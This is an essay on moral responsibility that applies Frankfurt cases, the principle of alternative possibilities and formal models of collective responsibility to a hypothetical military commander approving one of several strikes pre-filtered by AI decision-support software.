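# Frankfurt Cases, Reasons-Responsiveness and Commanders Who Choose from Machine-Limited Options

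## The commander, the machine's list and what it means to own a choice

Moral responsibility is what makes a person a fitting target of praise, blame, gratitude or resentment for something they did. Philosophers have long argued over whether someone can be responsible for an act to which they had no alternative. The argument developed around free will and determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. It now also bears on war, where commanders choose targets with the help of software that sorts through more material than a staff could read and presents a few candidates. The commander approves one or none, and may never learn what the software left out. If the chosen strike turns out worse than another that was possible, was the choice still the commander's?

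Some philosophers hold that responsibility requires a real alternative. Others deny it, following an argument Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Another school bases responsibility on a person's sensitivity to reasons. A more recent proposal places control in the whole targeting organisation, including its software, and not just in the person who presses the button.

### Software that proposes, people who decide

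A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or filters options while a human keeps formal authority to decide. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that states have charged with protecting people in armed conflict, described military systems of this kind in its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. According to the ICRC, they combine sources such as satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals to produce analyses, recommendations and predictions for decision-makers.

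Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe systems that can filter information and flag what seems relevant. Systems can also forecast events, such as where enemy troops will move, and recommend targets or a best course of action. One system may do any or all of this. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. They cite reports of software that is already used in the second phase and can build a target list by looking for people whose daily habits correlate with those of existing suspects. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, also places most current use in planning and targeting, before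 force is used, and in judging the effects of attacks.

Blanchard and Bruun point out that a system that prioritises targets influences which of them the user sees and concentrates on. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence policy, was prompted by the American use of the Maven Smart System against Iran. It calls the danger a "triage trap", in which the workflow determines in advance which options a commander ever sees. The same tools can also widen the field, and Blanchard and Bruun list a larger range of courses of action among their intended benefits. Staff officers have always drawn up short lists too, but a commander can ask a staff officer what other options there were.

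Unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects and strikes targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, a decision-support system harms nobody until a person accepts its output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore look for safeguards in the user's ability to challenge, correct or disregard that output. The distinction can blur in practice. In manual mode, the American Patriot missile system selects the target and the operator engages it, while in auto-fire mode the system does both.

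Formal authority stays with a person partly because of the law. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, requires people to determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and the ICRC holds that they remain accountable for those determinations whatever tools they use. The ICRC does not object to the tools themselves and thinks that careful use may reduce civilian harm. But it worries that an officer may act as a "human rubber stamp", attacking on the basis of a machine's output without weighing other reasonably available information. This worry has a psychological basis in automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The bias grows stronger under stress.

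But a commander can avoid that failing entirely, study every candidate with care, and still have studied only the candidates that reached the screen.

### Forty strikes, three on the screen

Suppose a commander has orders to stop an enemy column by dusk. Forty different strikes are possible. The software assesses them all and displays three, A, B and C, with a button to approve none. One of the thirty-seven it leaves out, D, would stop the column as surely as A and kill fewer civilians. The commander does not know about D, cannot order a strike that is not on the screen, and has no time to repeat the search. After studying the three options, the commander approves A. The strike stops the column but kills some civilians who would have lived if D had been chosen.

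The case is invented and simpler than any real operation, and it doesn't explain why D is missing. The cause could be bad data, a ranking rule that gives speed more weight than civilian lives, or a designer's decision years earlier to show no more than three candidates. Blanchard and Bruun make the general point that a system's design may create the risk of misleading output, even when no operator makes a mistake.

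Five variants change the case in ways that matter to the dispute.

1. Hidden backup. Unknown to the commander, a second system would launch strike A if the commander refused it. The commander approves A, so the backup never comes into play.
2. Idle filter. With all forty strikes on the screen, the commander would still have approved A, and for the same reasons.
3. Active filter. With all forty on the screen, the commander would have approved D.
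4. Single candidate. The screen shows A alone, with the button to approve nothing.
5. Unusable refusal. The button is on the screen and works, but the commander has only seconds, too few to find grounds for refusing, and knows that superiors treat a refusal without grounds as disobedience.

In all five variants, the commander has a refusal option, at least on paper, and can approve none of the candidates. Refusing normally means that the column gets through unless someone else stops it. The variants can also be combined. A case with a single candidate could include a hidden backup, and the filter that reduced forty strikes to one could be idle or active.

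The idle and active filters would leave identical records, because in both cases the commander sees the same screen and presses the same button at the same moment, and the same people die. The cases differ only in what the commander would have done with a longer list, so an investigator with every software log would still need to find out something about the commander. The idle case is also awkward because its commander would have seen D, which was equally effective and less deadly to civilians, and still approved A, perhaps because the unit had practised A's method or because the commander cared little about the civilians.

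### Three senses of owning a choice

The question of whether the choice of A was really the commander's can mean several things. The philosopher Gary Watson separated two of them in 1996, in reply to Susan Wolf. Wolf had criticised theories on which people are responsible for whatever comes from their "real self", meaning their own values and will. She argued that such theories only trace bad acts back to a person, whereas blame goes deeper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Watson accepted that tracing an act to a person is not the whole of responsibility but denied that it is superficial, because an act that comes from someone's values shows what they stand for. This is responsibility as attributability, in which the act expresses the agent's own judgement. In the commander's case, the question is whether approving A shows how this commander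 weighs the mission against civilian lives.

Accountability is the sense of responsibility in which praise or blame is fitting. Holding people accountable means making demands on them and responding adversely when they fall short, which raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. Watson's example is a person whose "squalid circumstances" made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for the standards others apply to them. Full blame may be unfair even if the act is truly theirs. Accountability also requires more than causing harm. Someone who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch, with no reason to expect that result, may not deserve blame for it.

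Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added a third kind of responsibility, answerability, which means that others can properly ask the agent to justify what they did. He thought it distinct from attributability because some things reflect deeply on us without resting on reasons we could offer. For example, a mother may go on caring for a son who has become a serial killer, even though she judges him worthless. Smith (2012), in a reply with the same main title, denied that there are three kinds of responsibility. She argued that the mother's care does rest on reasons, since a shared history with her son sustains it, and a woman who had given the child up at birth would presumably not feel it. On Smith's view, answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and accountability is the form it takes when someone has violated an obligation to others.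 Smith conceded that she saw no way of rationally settling the disagreement over such examples, but the commander's case does not depend on it. Approving a strike is a deliberate act done for reasons, and both philosophers think people are answerable for what reflects their evaluative judgements.

Decision support separates the three senses for another reason. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, matches each to a question: whose decision was it, who can justify it, and who is to blame? The same person is often the answer to all three, but need not be. A manager may take the blame for an employee's decision. A person who relied on an opaque system may be unable to justify the result and still deserve blame for relying on the system.

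Zeiser's main example is Susan, a recruiter who uses software to rank applicants. If she follows its suggestions without understanding which qualities were decisive, values she never endorsed have shaped the outcome, and the decision is less hers. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. The gap remains even if the software happens to favour the same qualities as Susan, because the decision expresses her agency only if she had some insight into what the software was favouring. This point is relevant to the idle filter, where the machine's selection and the commander's preference also happen to agree.

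Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, applies all three senses to a similar case. Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects a candidate named April on the recommendation of accredited software that has a hidden racial bias. On the argument Kozlovski reports, Herbert is not accountable for the discrimination because he had no way of knowing that he was discriminating. He is not answerable for it because he cannot explain the recommendation, and the discrimination reflects none of his values.

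The commander resembles Susan and Herbert only in part. Susan and Herbert lack insight into why the software favoured the candidate in front of them, whereas the commander may understand A perfectly well, including how many civilians it is likely to kill, and know nothing of D. If a relative of the dead asked why the commander struck A rather than B, C or D, the commander could give reasons for rejecting B and C but could only say that D was not on the list.

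The discussion so far concerns moral responsibility, which only partly overlaps with legal responsibility. Criminal law often judges people by what a reasonable person could have done, even when a defendant's condition made that much harder. For the commander, one legal question is whether those attacking took all feasible precautions to spare civilians, which is narrower than whether the choice was the commander's own. A lawful strike can also be unwise. In British targeting doctrine, according to the War on the Rocks commentary, a legal adviser says whether the force could lawfully strike the target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should.

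### Could the commander have done otherwise?

Philosophers have drawn the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) from the familiar excuse "I had no choice." It holds that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) illustrates it with Kurt, who steals a colleague's lunch. Kurt seems blameworthy until we learn that a bully coerced him or that someone had brainwashed him. PAP states only a necessary condition, so a person with many alternatives may still have a different excuse, as Kurt would if he had reasonably mistaken the lunch for his own. Both sides in the debate over determinism usually took the principle for granted until Frankfurt argued that a person who acts for their own reasons can be responsible even when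 a backup that is never used has ruled out every alternative.

The commander's case is difficult for PAP because it is unclear what counts as doing otherwise. If anything except approving A counts, the commander had three alternatives (B, C and refusal), and a commander shown only one candidate could still refuse. PAP then excuses neither commander. Yet "nobody showed me D" sounds like a serious defence, and the availability of B does not answer it. If the relevant alternative is instead D, which would have achieved the same result with fewer deaths, the commander did not have it, and PAP seems to excuse the choice. That is also hard to accept, since the commander looked at A, knew roughly whom it would kill, and ordered it. It is even harder to accept in the idle filter case, where the commander would not have chosen D even if it had been listed.

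Part of the trouble is that the protest conflates two excuses, the commander's inability to order D and the commander's ignorance of it. Ignorance has its own conditions as an excuse, and PAP does not cover it. A commander who had learned of D some other way but still could not select it would have only the excuse of inability.

With the hidden backup in place, the commander could have withheld approval but could not have prevented the strike. Responsibility for an act is distinct from responsibility for its consequences, and the commander had an alternative only to the act. PAP may therefore give different results for the approval and the deaths.

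When refusal is available but unusable, it is unclear whether the commander "could" have refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Keyne, who hands his wallet to a mugger who demands his money or his life. In one context it is natural to say that Keyne could have refused, because he controlled his arm and knew how to say no, but in another it is natural to deny this, because a rational man who values his life above his wallet had no other option. The entry finds no clear answer, and adds that the ability to do otherwise comes in degrees, with no non-arbitrary point at which pressure removes it. The commander, likewise, could physically have reached the button. Another minute, or a superior who did not punish refusals, would have made refusing easier, but PAP includes no threshold for how easy refusing must be to count as an alternative.

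## The view that responsibility requires a real alternative

The case for PAP begins with excuses that almost everyone accepts. We hesitate to blame someone who steals because of severe kleptomania, and we may judge a criminal less harshly after learning that a brain tumour led to the crimes. Similarly, someone who gives money away under a compulsion earns little credit for generosity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects such cases as evidence for PAP, which offers one explanation for all of them: none of these people could have acted differently.

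A critic can accept all these judgements and reject the explanation. The kleptomaniac lacks normal self-control as well as an alternative, and perhaps only the impaired self-control excuses the theft. A better test would involve a person with sound faculties and no alternatives. The commander is close to being such a person, because the software shortened the list of options without impairing the commander's judgement. The familiar excuses therefore give the commander little direct help, and a defence of PAP needs arguments that do not rely on impairment.

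One such argument starts from the difference between what we do and what merely happens to us. Blushing and stumbling happen to people, and some philosophers think this is because the person had no power to do anything else. If every action requires an alternative, then so does every action for which someone is responsible, and PAP follows. But an addict who takes a drug from an irresistible urge still seems to do something. The argument also doesn't help much with the commander's case, because nobody doubts that approving A was an action.

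Other arguments are moral, such as the argument that it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid. However, many philosophers follow P. F. Strawson in tying responsibility to attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and our sense of what is fair may depend on those attitudes. Someone who doubts that blame requires an alternative will probably also doubt that fair blame requires one, so the appeal to fairness risks restating PAP.

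The derivation from "ought implies can" has more structure. This principle, usually associated with Kant, holds that nobody can have a moral duty to do what is impossible for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to Kristin, who robs a bank:

1. If Kristin is blameworthy for robbing the bank, then she ought not to have robbed it.
2. If she ought not to have robbed it, then she could have refrained.
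3. Therefore, if she is blameworthy for robbing it, she could have refrained.

Step 1 links blame to wrongdoing, and a few philosophers dispute that link. Step 2 is the principle that "ought implies can", with refraining counted as something a person does. The conclusion covers only blame. A person who deserves praise did what they ought to have done, so the principle does not require that they could have done anything else.

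That limit matters little for the commander, who faces blame. If the commander is blameworthy for not ordering D, then the commander ought to have ordered D, and therefore could have. But the commander could not have ordered D, and so is not blameworthy for failing to. This argument does not excuse the commander for approving A, because the commander could have refrained from approving it.

### What should the commander have done instead?

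David Widerker, who defended PAP for many years, used these ideas to challenge Frankfurt. Suppose that Jones decides, for selfish reasons, to break a promise. Unknown to him, a neuroscientist would have forced the same decision on him if he had not made it himself. Frankfurt blames Jones. Capes (2024), in *The W-Defense Defended*, quotes Widerker's response: "tell me what, in your opinion, should he have done instead?" Frankfurt cannot say that Jones should have decided to keep the promise, because that was not in Jones's power.

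Capes sets out the argument behind the question in two premises. A person is blameworthy for an act only if it would have been reasonable to expect them not to do it, and that expectation is reasonable only if they could have avoided the act. The expectation must be reasonable for a morally competent judge who knows all the relevant facts. So an investigator who has learned about D must also take into account that the commander could not order it.

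Capes supports the first premise by pointing out that it explains why we excuse small children and people who act in blameless ignorance, even when they could have acted differently. It therefore covers both the ignorance and the inability in the commander's protest that nobody showed them D. For the second premise, he describes Sandy and George, who see a child drowning when nobody else is near. Sandy can swim out, but George is recovering from open-heart surgery and cannot. We expect Sandy, but not George, to rescue the child. If George suddenly regained the ability and knew it, we would expect him to do so too. The next day Sandy comes across twenty drowning children and has time to save only some of them. Nobody could reasonably expect her to save more than she can.

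Frankfurt rejected the first premise. The neuroscientist makes it unreasonable to expect Jones to decide differently, but had nothing to do with the decision Jones made. Michael McKenna, who sides with Frankfurt, answers Widerker's question by inviting us to look at what Jones has done. Capes admits that both ways of looking at the case have some appeal. He uses a version of what philosophers call the flicker defence, blaming Jones for deciding *on his own* to break the promise, because Jones could have avoided deciding on his own.

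John Martin Fischer objects that the argument presupposes "ought implies can", which he rejects. Widerker tried to separate the argument from that principle. In his example, a borrower promises to return a book on a certain day, but it is stolen the day before. Widerker holds that the borrower still ought to return the book, although we can no longer reasonably expect him to. Capes doubts that any duty survives the theft, and concedes that the argument probably entails "ought implies can". Because he finds the premises so plausible, he takes this as a reason to accept the principle.

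*Rescuing PAP from Widerker's Brain-Malfunction Case* (2015) describes Widerker's later "unexpected about-face," in which he came to think PAP probably false, largely because he accepted that circumstances can rule out every alternative without in any way bringing about the act. In *A defense of Frankfurt-friendly libertarianism*, Widerker develops an account of blame that does not rely on the principle.

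Only the hidden-backup variant leaves the commander, like Jones, without an alternative. In the others, Widerker's question of what the agent should have done instead has an answer, usually "approve none". Most choices from a machine-limited list therefore leave the commander an alternative, so PAP does not excuse the commander for striking.

"Order D" does not answer Widerker's question, and PAP excuses the commander for not choosing it. Suppose that A killed ten civilians, that C would have stopped the column and killed six, and that D would have killed four. We can blame the commander for choosing A over C, and so for four of the deaths, but not for failing to save the two more people whom D would have saved. A commander who chose C would be in the same position as Sandy with the twenty children.

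"Approve none" may still be a bad choice. If the column would have gone on to kill hundreds, the commander should not have refused every strike. If A was also the least harmful strike on the screen, the commander was right to approve it. The commander is then blameless because the choice was justified, and that defense does not depend on PAP.

### When refusing is costly

All this assumes that the commander was able to refuse. In the case of the unusable button, as with Keyne and the mugger, that depends on whether we hold fixed only the fact that the button worked, or also the lack of time and an ordinary wish to avoid punishment.

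Yet the two cases differ in who bears the loss. Keyne gives up his own money to save his own life, as any reasonable person would. The commander who gives in to pressure escapes punishment, but other people die, and it is far from obvious that any reasonable person would give in to avoid a reprimand. The comparison would be closer if the penalty were death. Widerker's first premise addresses the issue more directly than the word "can" does, because it concerns whether we could reasonably have expected the commander to refuse. The answer will depend on how severe the penalty was and how many lives were at stake, so it may come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count this against PAP, provided that our judgements of responsibility come in matching degrees.

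A commander can be mistaken about whether refusal was possible. The entry gives the example of Fred, who feels sure he can resist a cigarette but cannot, and his sister Fanny, who feels too weak to resist but could have done so with a little effort. A commander who wrongly believes that superiors punish every refusal resembles Fanny, because refusal was possible. If the commander had good grounds for that belief, it might still be unreasonable to expect them to refuse.

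Defenders of PAP usually allow the alternative to lie in the past. Tom, who becomes violent when drunk, could not help throwing a punch, but he could have stayed sober, and this is enough for blame. Similarly, a commander who agreed months earlier to a procedure that leaves only seconds for refusal may have had the relevant alternative then. That agreement is a weaker basis for blame if the commander had no idea, even in outline, how the procedure would later limit the choice. A commander posted to the unit last week would have made no such agreement and could not be blamed on this basis.

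### Responsibility as a strategy to prevent the outcome

Computer scientists have turned PAP into a formal definition, which they use to study decisions that several people or machines make together. They often credit the principle to Frankfurt, who stated it in order to attack it. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) represent a decision procedure as a tree whose branching points are decisions and whose end points are outcomes, "yes" or "no". On their definition, an agent *a* can secure an outcome *o* at any end point where *o* has occurred, and at any earlier point where *a* has an action that, whatever the others do, leads to a point from which *a* can secure *o*. The set of all such points is *win*(*a*, *o*). Agent *a* is responsible for the actual outcome if events passed through a decision point from which *a* could have secured the opposite one.

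Their example is the procedure for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The President must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn their keys simultaneously. The keys are 12 feet apart, so neither officer can turn both. If the missiles are launched, the President and both officers are all responsible, because any of them could have stopped the launch. If an enemy attacks with nuclear weapons and the President does not order retaliation, then under the definition nobody is responsible for the missiles not being launched. The President could not guarantee that both officers would turn their keys, and the officers could do nothing without the order. Naumov and Tao call this a responsibility gap.

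*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), by the same authors, describes a closer parallel to the refusal button. In most of the American colonies, the assembly, the governor and the king could each block a bill, but none could guarantee that it would become law. When a bill became law, all three were responsible.

Like the governor, the commander can block whatever arrives but cannot introduce anything. The commander is therefore responsible for strike A, because refusing would have prevented it. D would have gone ahead only if the software had listed it and the commander had approved it. The designers could not guarantee that the commander would approve D, and the commander could not guarantee that the software would list it. Nobody is therefore responsible for the failure to strike with D, just as nobody is responsible for the absence of a launch in the President's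 case.

This result is hard to accept in the case of the active filter, because that commander would have approved D if the designers had not cut the list to three. But the definition requires a strategy that works whatever the others do, so what this commander would have done is irrelevant. Naumov and Tao mention a separate kind of responsibility, for "seeing to it" that something happens, which the President bears for the launch not happening. The designers might bear it for the absence of D.

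Naumov and Tao prove that a yes-or-no procedure in which everyone knows all earlier moves has no gaps if and only if every path through it includes a point where one person can secure either outcome alone. In the commander's case, one person would need the power both to put D on the screen and to approve it. A commander who could call up any of the forty strikes would have that power.

Results also depend on how one describes the harm. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, imagine three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of two lakes, and two loads in the same lake kill the fish there. Without knowing what the others will do, two factories choose Lake B, and its fish die. Each of the two is responsible for the death of the fish in Lake B, since it could have used its other lake. But if the harm is described as the death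 of fish in any lake, no factory is responsible, since none could protect all three lakes alone.

The commander is responsible for the deaths that A caused, and also for the harm described more broadly as civilians dying in a strike, because refusing would have prevented both. But suppose the harm is described as "civilians die or the column gets through", and every strike on the screen would kill civilians. Then the commander could not have prevented it and is not responsible under the definition. An inquiry could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same approval, depending on how it describes the harm.

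### Does any alternative count?

If any alternative satisfies PAP, one bad option and a refusal button satisfy it, and PAP hardly restricts blame at all. The same problem arises without software. Kurt could have sat down and whistled a tune instead of stealing the lunch, but it is hard to see how that could explain why he is responsible for the theft.

McKenna proposed a stricter principle, on which responsibility requires an alternative that was within the person's control, less morally bad than what they did, and reasonable to consider from their own point of view. He thinks a suitable Frankfurt case defeats this principle too. D does not meet the control condition. C, in the example with numbers, meets all three conditions. Refusal meets them if the button is usable and letting the column through would have been less bad than the deaths from A.

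This stricter principle implies that a commander who picks the least bad option from a list of terrible ones is not responsible for the strike. That may be right about blame, but it is much less plausible about answerability, since relatives of the dead could still properly ask the commander to justify the order. The principle therefore looks best as a condition on blame alone.

Knowledge also matters in the formal work. Naumov and Tao imagine Alice holding one long and one short straw while Bob picks. Bob could have picked the other straw, so the simple definition makes him responsible for drawing the wrong one. Since this is absurd, they also require that he know which choice would have worked. If the screen gives no casualty estimates, a commander who picks A over C is in Bob's position regarding the four extra deaths, at least if there was no time to ask for estimates. The commander still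 knows that refusing would prevent the strike, and so remains responsible for striking.

Derk Pereboom sets a stricter requirement, that the person must have had some understanding that the alternative would clear them of blame. Moya (2011), in *On the Very Idea of a Robust Alternative*, thinks this is too strict. He describes a doctor who sees a driver run over a pedestrian and speed off. She calls an ambulance but is too tired to do more, although she believes she is carrying her first-aid case. Later she finds that she had picked up the wrong case and could not have treated the victim. She is still to blame, because she should at least have opened the case. If the lock had also jammed, an honest attempt to open it would have been enough. If she had known beforehand that it was jammed, the phone call alone would probably have cleared her. Moya's rule is that a person who cannot do the best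 act must do the next best one reasonably in their power. If they don't know that the best act is impossible, this means trying to do it.

For the commander, asking whether the software can show more options corresponds to opening the case. A commander who had time to ask but didn't is open to blame, even if the answer would have been no and even though D was never available. In the original example, the commander knows there is no time for another search, so Moya's rule requires only the best choice among A, B, C and refusal.

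## Frankfurt's argument that a missing alternative does not excuse

Widerker's question rests on the assumption that people who had no alternative are excused for that reason alone. Frankfurt (1969) had set out to refute that assumption in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. He pointed out that in the usual examples, such as a hypnotist's suggestion or an inner compulsion, the same circumstance both makes the act unavoidable and produces it. But a circumstance could make an act unavoidable without helping to bring it about. Frankfurt thought that such a circumstance excuses nobody, and that PAP, which treats all unavoidable acts alike, is therefore false.

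### Three men and a threat

Frankfurt began with coercion because it seems to strongly support PAP. People who act under coercion could not have done otherwise, and we do not blame them, so the lack of an alternative seems to be what excuses them. To test this, he imagined a man named Jones who decides, for his own reasons, to do something. Someone then threatens to punish Jones unless he does that very thing, and the penalty is so harsh that any reasonable person would give in. Jones does it. Frankfurt argued that Jones's responsibility depends on what led him to act, and he described three versions of the case.

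Jones₁ is not a reasonable man. Once he has decided to do something, he does it regardless of the consequences, so the threat has no effect on him. He is as responsible as he would have been without it. But he is not a counterexample to PAP, because a threat that could not influence him did not take away his alternatives.

Jones₂ is so frightened that he forgets his earlier decision and thinks only of the penalty. He may be fully responsible for the decision, and it may tell us something about his character. But he is not responsible for the act, because the decision played no part in it.

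Jones₃ takes the threat seriously and would have given in if he had needed to. But he had already made up his mind, and he acts only on the reasons he had before the threat. Frankfurt admitted that it would be very hard to know this about a real person, who might have acted from both motives. If we did know it, he thought, we should judge Jones₃ just as if we had never heard of the threat.

Frankfurt was inclined to say that Jones₃ was not coerced, but he argued that it makes no difference whether he was. If Jones₃ was not coerced, then coercion requires both an irresistible threat and a person who acts because of it. If he was coerced, then coercion excuses only people who act because of it. Either way, when coercion excuses people, it does so because the threat led them to act, not because they lacked an alternative.

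A defender of PAP can reply that Jones₃ did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. The same uncertainty about "could" arises for Keyne and the mugger. Frankfurt changed the example so that this uncertainty no longer mattered, without trying to resolve it.

### Jones and Black

In the new version, a man named Black wants Jones₄ to do something but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones₄ is about to make up his mind. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones₄ will decide, and if he sees that Jones₄ is going to decide otherwise, he will make sure that Jones₄ decides to do what Black wants, and does it. As it turns out, Jones₄ decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

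Frankfurt deliberately left Black's method open. Black might use a terrible threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the brain. Readers with their own theory of what "could have done otherwise" means can suppose that Black has whatever method they think would remove the ability to do otherwise. Frankfurt did not analyse that phrase or "morally responsible", and joked in a footnote that this might look like piracy.

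Frankfurt allowed that a machine programmed to do the same thing could replace Black, as could natural forces with no will behind them. The machine would only wait, unlike software that sorts a person's options beforehand. Frankfurt added that Robert Nozick had already used an example of the same type in lectures.

Philosophers now call stories of this kind Frankfurt cases. The backup is the counterfactual intervener, which would step in if the person were about to choose differently but never does. The events that really led to the act are the actual sequence. Frankfurt's argument depends on comparing the actual sequence with what would have happened had Black never existed. In both, Jones deliberates in the same way, decides for the same reasons and does the same thing. Since removing Black would not change what happened or why, Frankfurt concluded that Black's presence should not count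 when we judge Jones. This applies to praise as well as blame. It would be odd to deny Jones credit for a generous act because of a man who stood by and did nothing.

John Locke told a similar story in the seventeenth century. Others carry a sleeping man into a room with someone he longs to see, and lock the door. He wakes and gladly stays, though he could not have left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the story does not refute PAP, because staying in the room is different from deciding to stay. We may hesitate to hold the man responsible for staying, and although we can hold him responsible for deciding to stay, he could have decided to leave and tried the handle. Frankfurt's version avoids this objection because Black is ready to control the decision as well as the act.

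Some philosophers distrust Frankfurt cases because they involve secret brain surgeons and other things that nobody meets in ordinary life. They suggest restricting PAP to ordinary circumstances, where it may still be a good guide. But some cases are more familiar. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a driving lesson in a car with two sets of controls. Sally steers to the right, and the instructor, who would have turned the car right if she had not, leaves her alone. This case has the same weakness as Locke's story, since Sally could at least have decided to turn left. In a later paper, Frankfurt imagined someone who takes a drug for pleasure without knowing that he is addicted to it. If he had not decided to take it, the addiction would have made him decide to, so he lacked even the alternative of deciding otherwise. If even one case is coherent, however strange, a person can be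 responsible without having had an alternative, and a principle restricted to ordinary circumstances means only that responsibility and alternatives usually go together.

### Acting only because there was no alternative

People do excuse those who truthfully say that they could not have done otherwise. Frankfurt argues that we do so because we assume this is why they acted. Someone who offers this excuse knowing that he acted for quite different reasons is being disingenuous.

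This suggests revising PAP slightly to say that a person is not responsible if they acted *because* they could not have done otherwise. Frankfurt considered and rejected this version. If determinism is true, past causes produce every act and, on the usual view, also rule out every alternative. Everyone would then act because they could not have done otherwise, so nobody would be responsible for anything. He proposed instead that a person is not responsible for what they did if they did it "only because" they could not have done otherwise.

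Because of the word "only", Frankfurt's replacement may not excuse people who do what they must but also act because they want to. Frankfurt describes another addict, who knows about his addiction, does not mind it and takes the drug gladly. The repaired version of PAP excuses him because his craving helps to produce the act. Frankfurt's replacement may not, if he also takes the drug because he really wants to. But merely wanting to do the act does not rule out the excuse. Jones₂ had wanted to do what the threat demanded, yet the replacement excuses him because he acted only from terror.

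The replacement principle gives a condition that removes responsibility but does not define what makes someone responsible. Frankfurt wrote only that a person who does what they really want "may well be" responsible. His opponents can also still use the repair he rejected, which David Blumenfeld defended in 1971. Jones did not act because of Black, so his case is no counterexample to the repair. Philosophers who think that determinism rules out responsibility can therefore accept everything Frankfurt wrote about Black and still hold that determinism is different. Black never intervenes, whereas under determinism the causes that exclude every alternative also lead the person to act. The usual answer is that these causes, unlike a hypnotist, leave a person's faculties working normally.

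### Flickers of freedom

The simplest reply to Frankfurt, which Capes used, is that Jones could at least have avoided acting *on his own*, in which case Black would have forced him to act. It is called the flicker defence, after Fischer's term for this kind of alternative, a "flicker of freedom".

Levy (2016), in *Blocking Blockage*, illustrates the argument with a man who shoots his enemy. If he had been about to put down the gun, a device in his brain would have made him shoot. Levy argues that a forced killing and a voluntary killing differ even if they look the same. The forced one may not be an action, any more than a muscle spasm is. So the man could have avoided voluntarily killing his enemy.

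Fischer accepts that such alternatives exist but thinks they are too slight to make anyone responsible. In *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Fischer (2012) imagines that Black has hidden a computer chip in Jones's brain. If Jones showed any inclination to vote for Romney, the chip would make him choose and vote for Obama. Jones votes for Obama on his own. Perhaps he could have shown the inclination and set off the chip, but then he would have been Black's puppet. Fischer asks why the possibility of becoming a puppet should make Jones responsible when he is not one. He argues that if alternatives ground responsibility, they must be *robust*, which requires at least voluntary behaviour and not just that something else might have happened to the person. Pereboom's test is stricter because it also requires some understanding.

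Defenders of the flicker have answered in two ways. Some treat the fact that Jones might have triggered the chip as a sign that nothing had determined his choice, which is what they think responsibility requires. On this account the flicker does not itself make Jones responsible, and the real dispute is about determinism. Levy goes further. He agrees that Frankfurt has refuted PAP if "could have done otherwise" means being able to perform a different voluntary act, but thinks that a person must at least have been able to avoid acting voluntarily. A necessary condition of responsibility need not be part of its explanation, though Levy finds it hard to see how it could fail to be. Having a shadow, for example, may be a necessary condition of standing in sunlight without explaining the sunlight.

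In *Alternative Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Eleonore Stump objects that the flicker defence must treat "deciding on one's own" as something Jones does, separate from deciding. She thinks this is either confused or helps Frankfurt. If deciding on one's own is a separate action, someone can construct a further case in which a backup guarantees that action too, and no flicker remains. William Rowe, who defends a form of the flicker, replied that causing one's own decision is not a further action. On his view, the difference is whether Jones or the intervener causes the decision. That avoids Stump's objection, but it also means that Jones has no alternative *action*, and most people thought PAP required one.

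### How does Black know?

Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to do. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet based a different defence of PAP, the dilemma defence, on this requirement. Suppose that Jones always blushes just before deciding to vote one way and never before deciding to vote the other way. The blush either determines the decision or it doesn't.

If the blush determines the decision, prior causes have already settled what Jones will choose. Black can safely stand aside, but a philosopher who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible, and assuming that he is would beg the question. If the blush does not determine the decision, Jones may be responsible, but he could still choose otherwise after blushing, and that would be an ordinary choice of his own, not a mere flicker of freedom. Kane argued that if Black waits to find out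 what Jones chooses, he is too late to control the choice.

Frankfurt anticipated part of this difficulty. In a footnote he imagined that Jones's face had always twitched before he decided one way and never before he decided the other. He argued that any plausible theory allows causal links between the earlier and later phases of a decision, and that the earlier phases need not themselves be determined. But unless those links guarantee the outcome, Black could predict wrongly this time, even if the twitch has always been a reliable sign.

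Stump developed the idea of phases in more detail. Her neurosurgeon, Grey, has found that whenever Jones wills to vote Republican, a chain of neurons beginning with *a*, *b* and *c* fires. When he wills to vote Democrat, a chain beginning with *x*, *y* and *z* fires. Grey's device stops the Democratic chain as soon as it starts and sets off the Republican one. Stump argues that an act of will does not exist until its chain is complete. She compares this to recognising her daughter across a crowded room, which feels instantaneous but takes many steps in the brain. If something interrupted those steps early, she would have no experience of recognition at all. The device can therefore act after the process has begun but before there is any choice. Nothing need have caused the chain to begin, so Jones's choice need not be determined.

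William Hasker asked Stump in correspondence whether the chain must run to its end once *a*, *b* and *c* have fired. If it need not, Jones could still change his mind, and if it must, he seems to have effectively decided before the chain began. Stump replied that an earlier decision would have its own chain of neurons, which Grey could monitor instead, unless decisions happen in a soul with no connection to the brain. This answers the objection that Grey must always act too late. It is less clear that it answers the rest of Hasker's question, because a chain that has started and might still stop seems to leave Jones some chance to decide otherwise, however brief.

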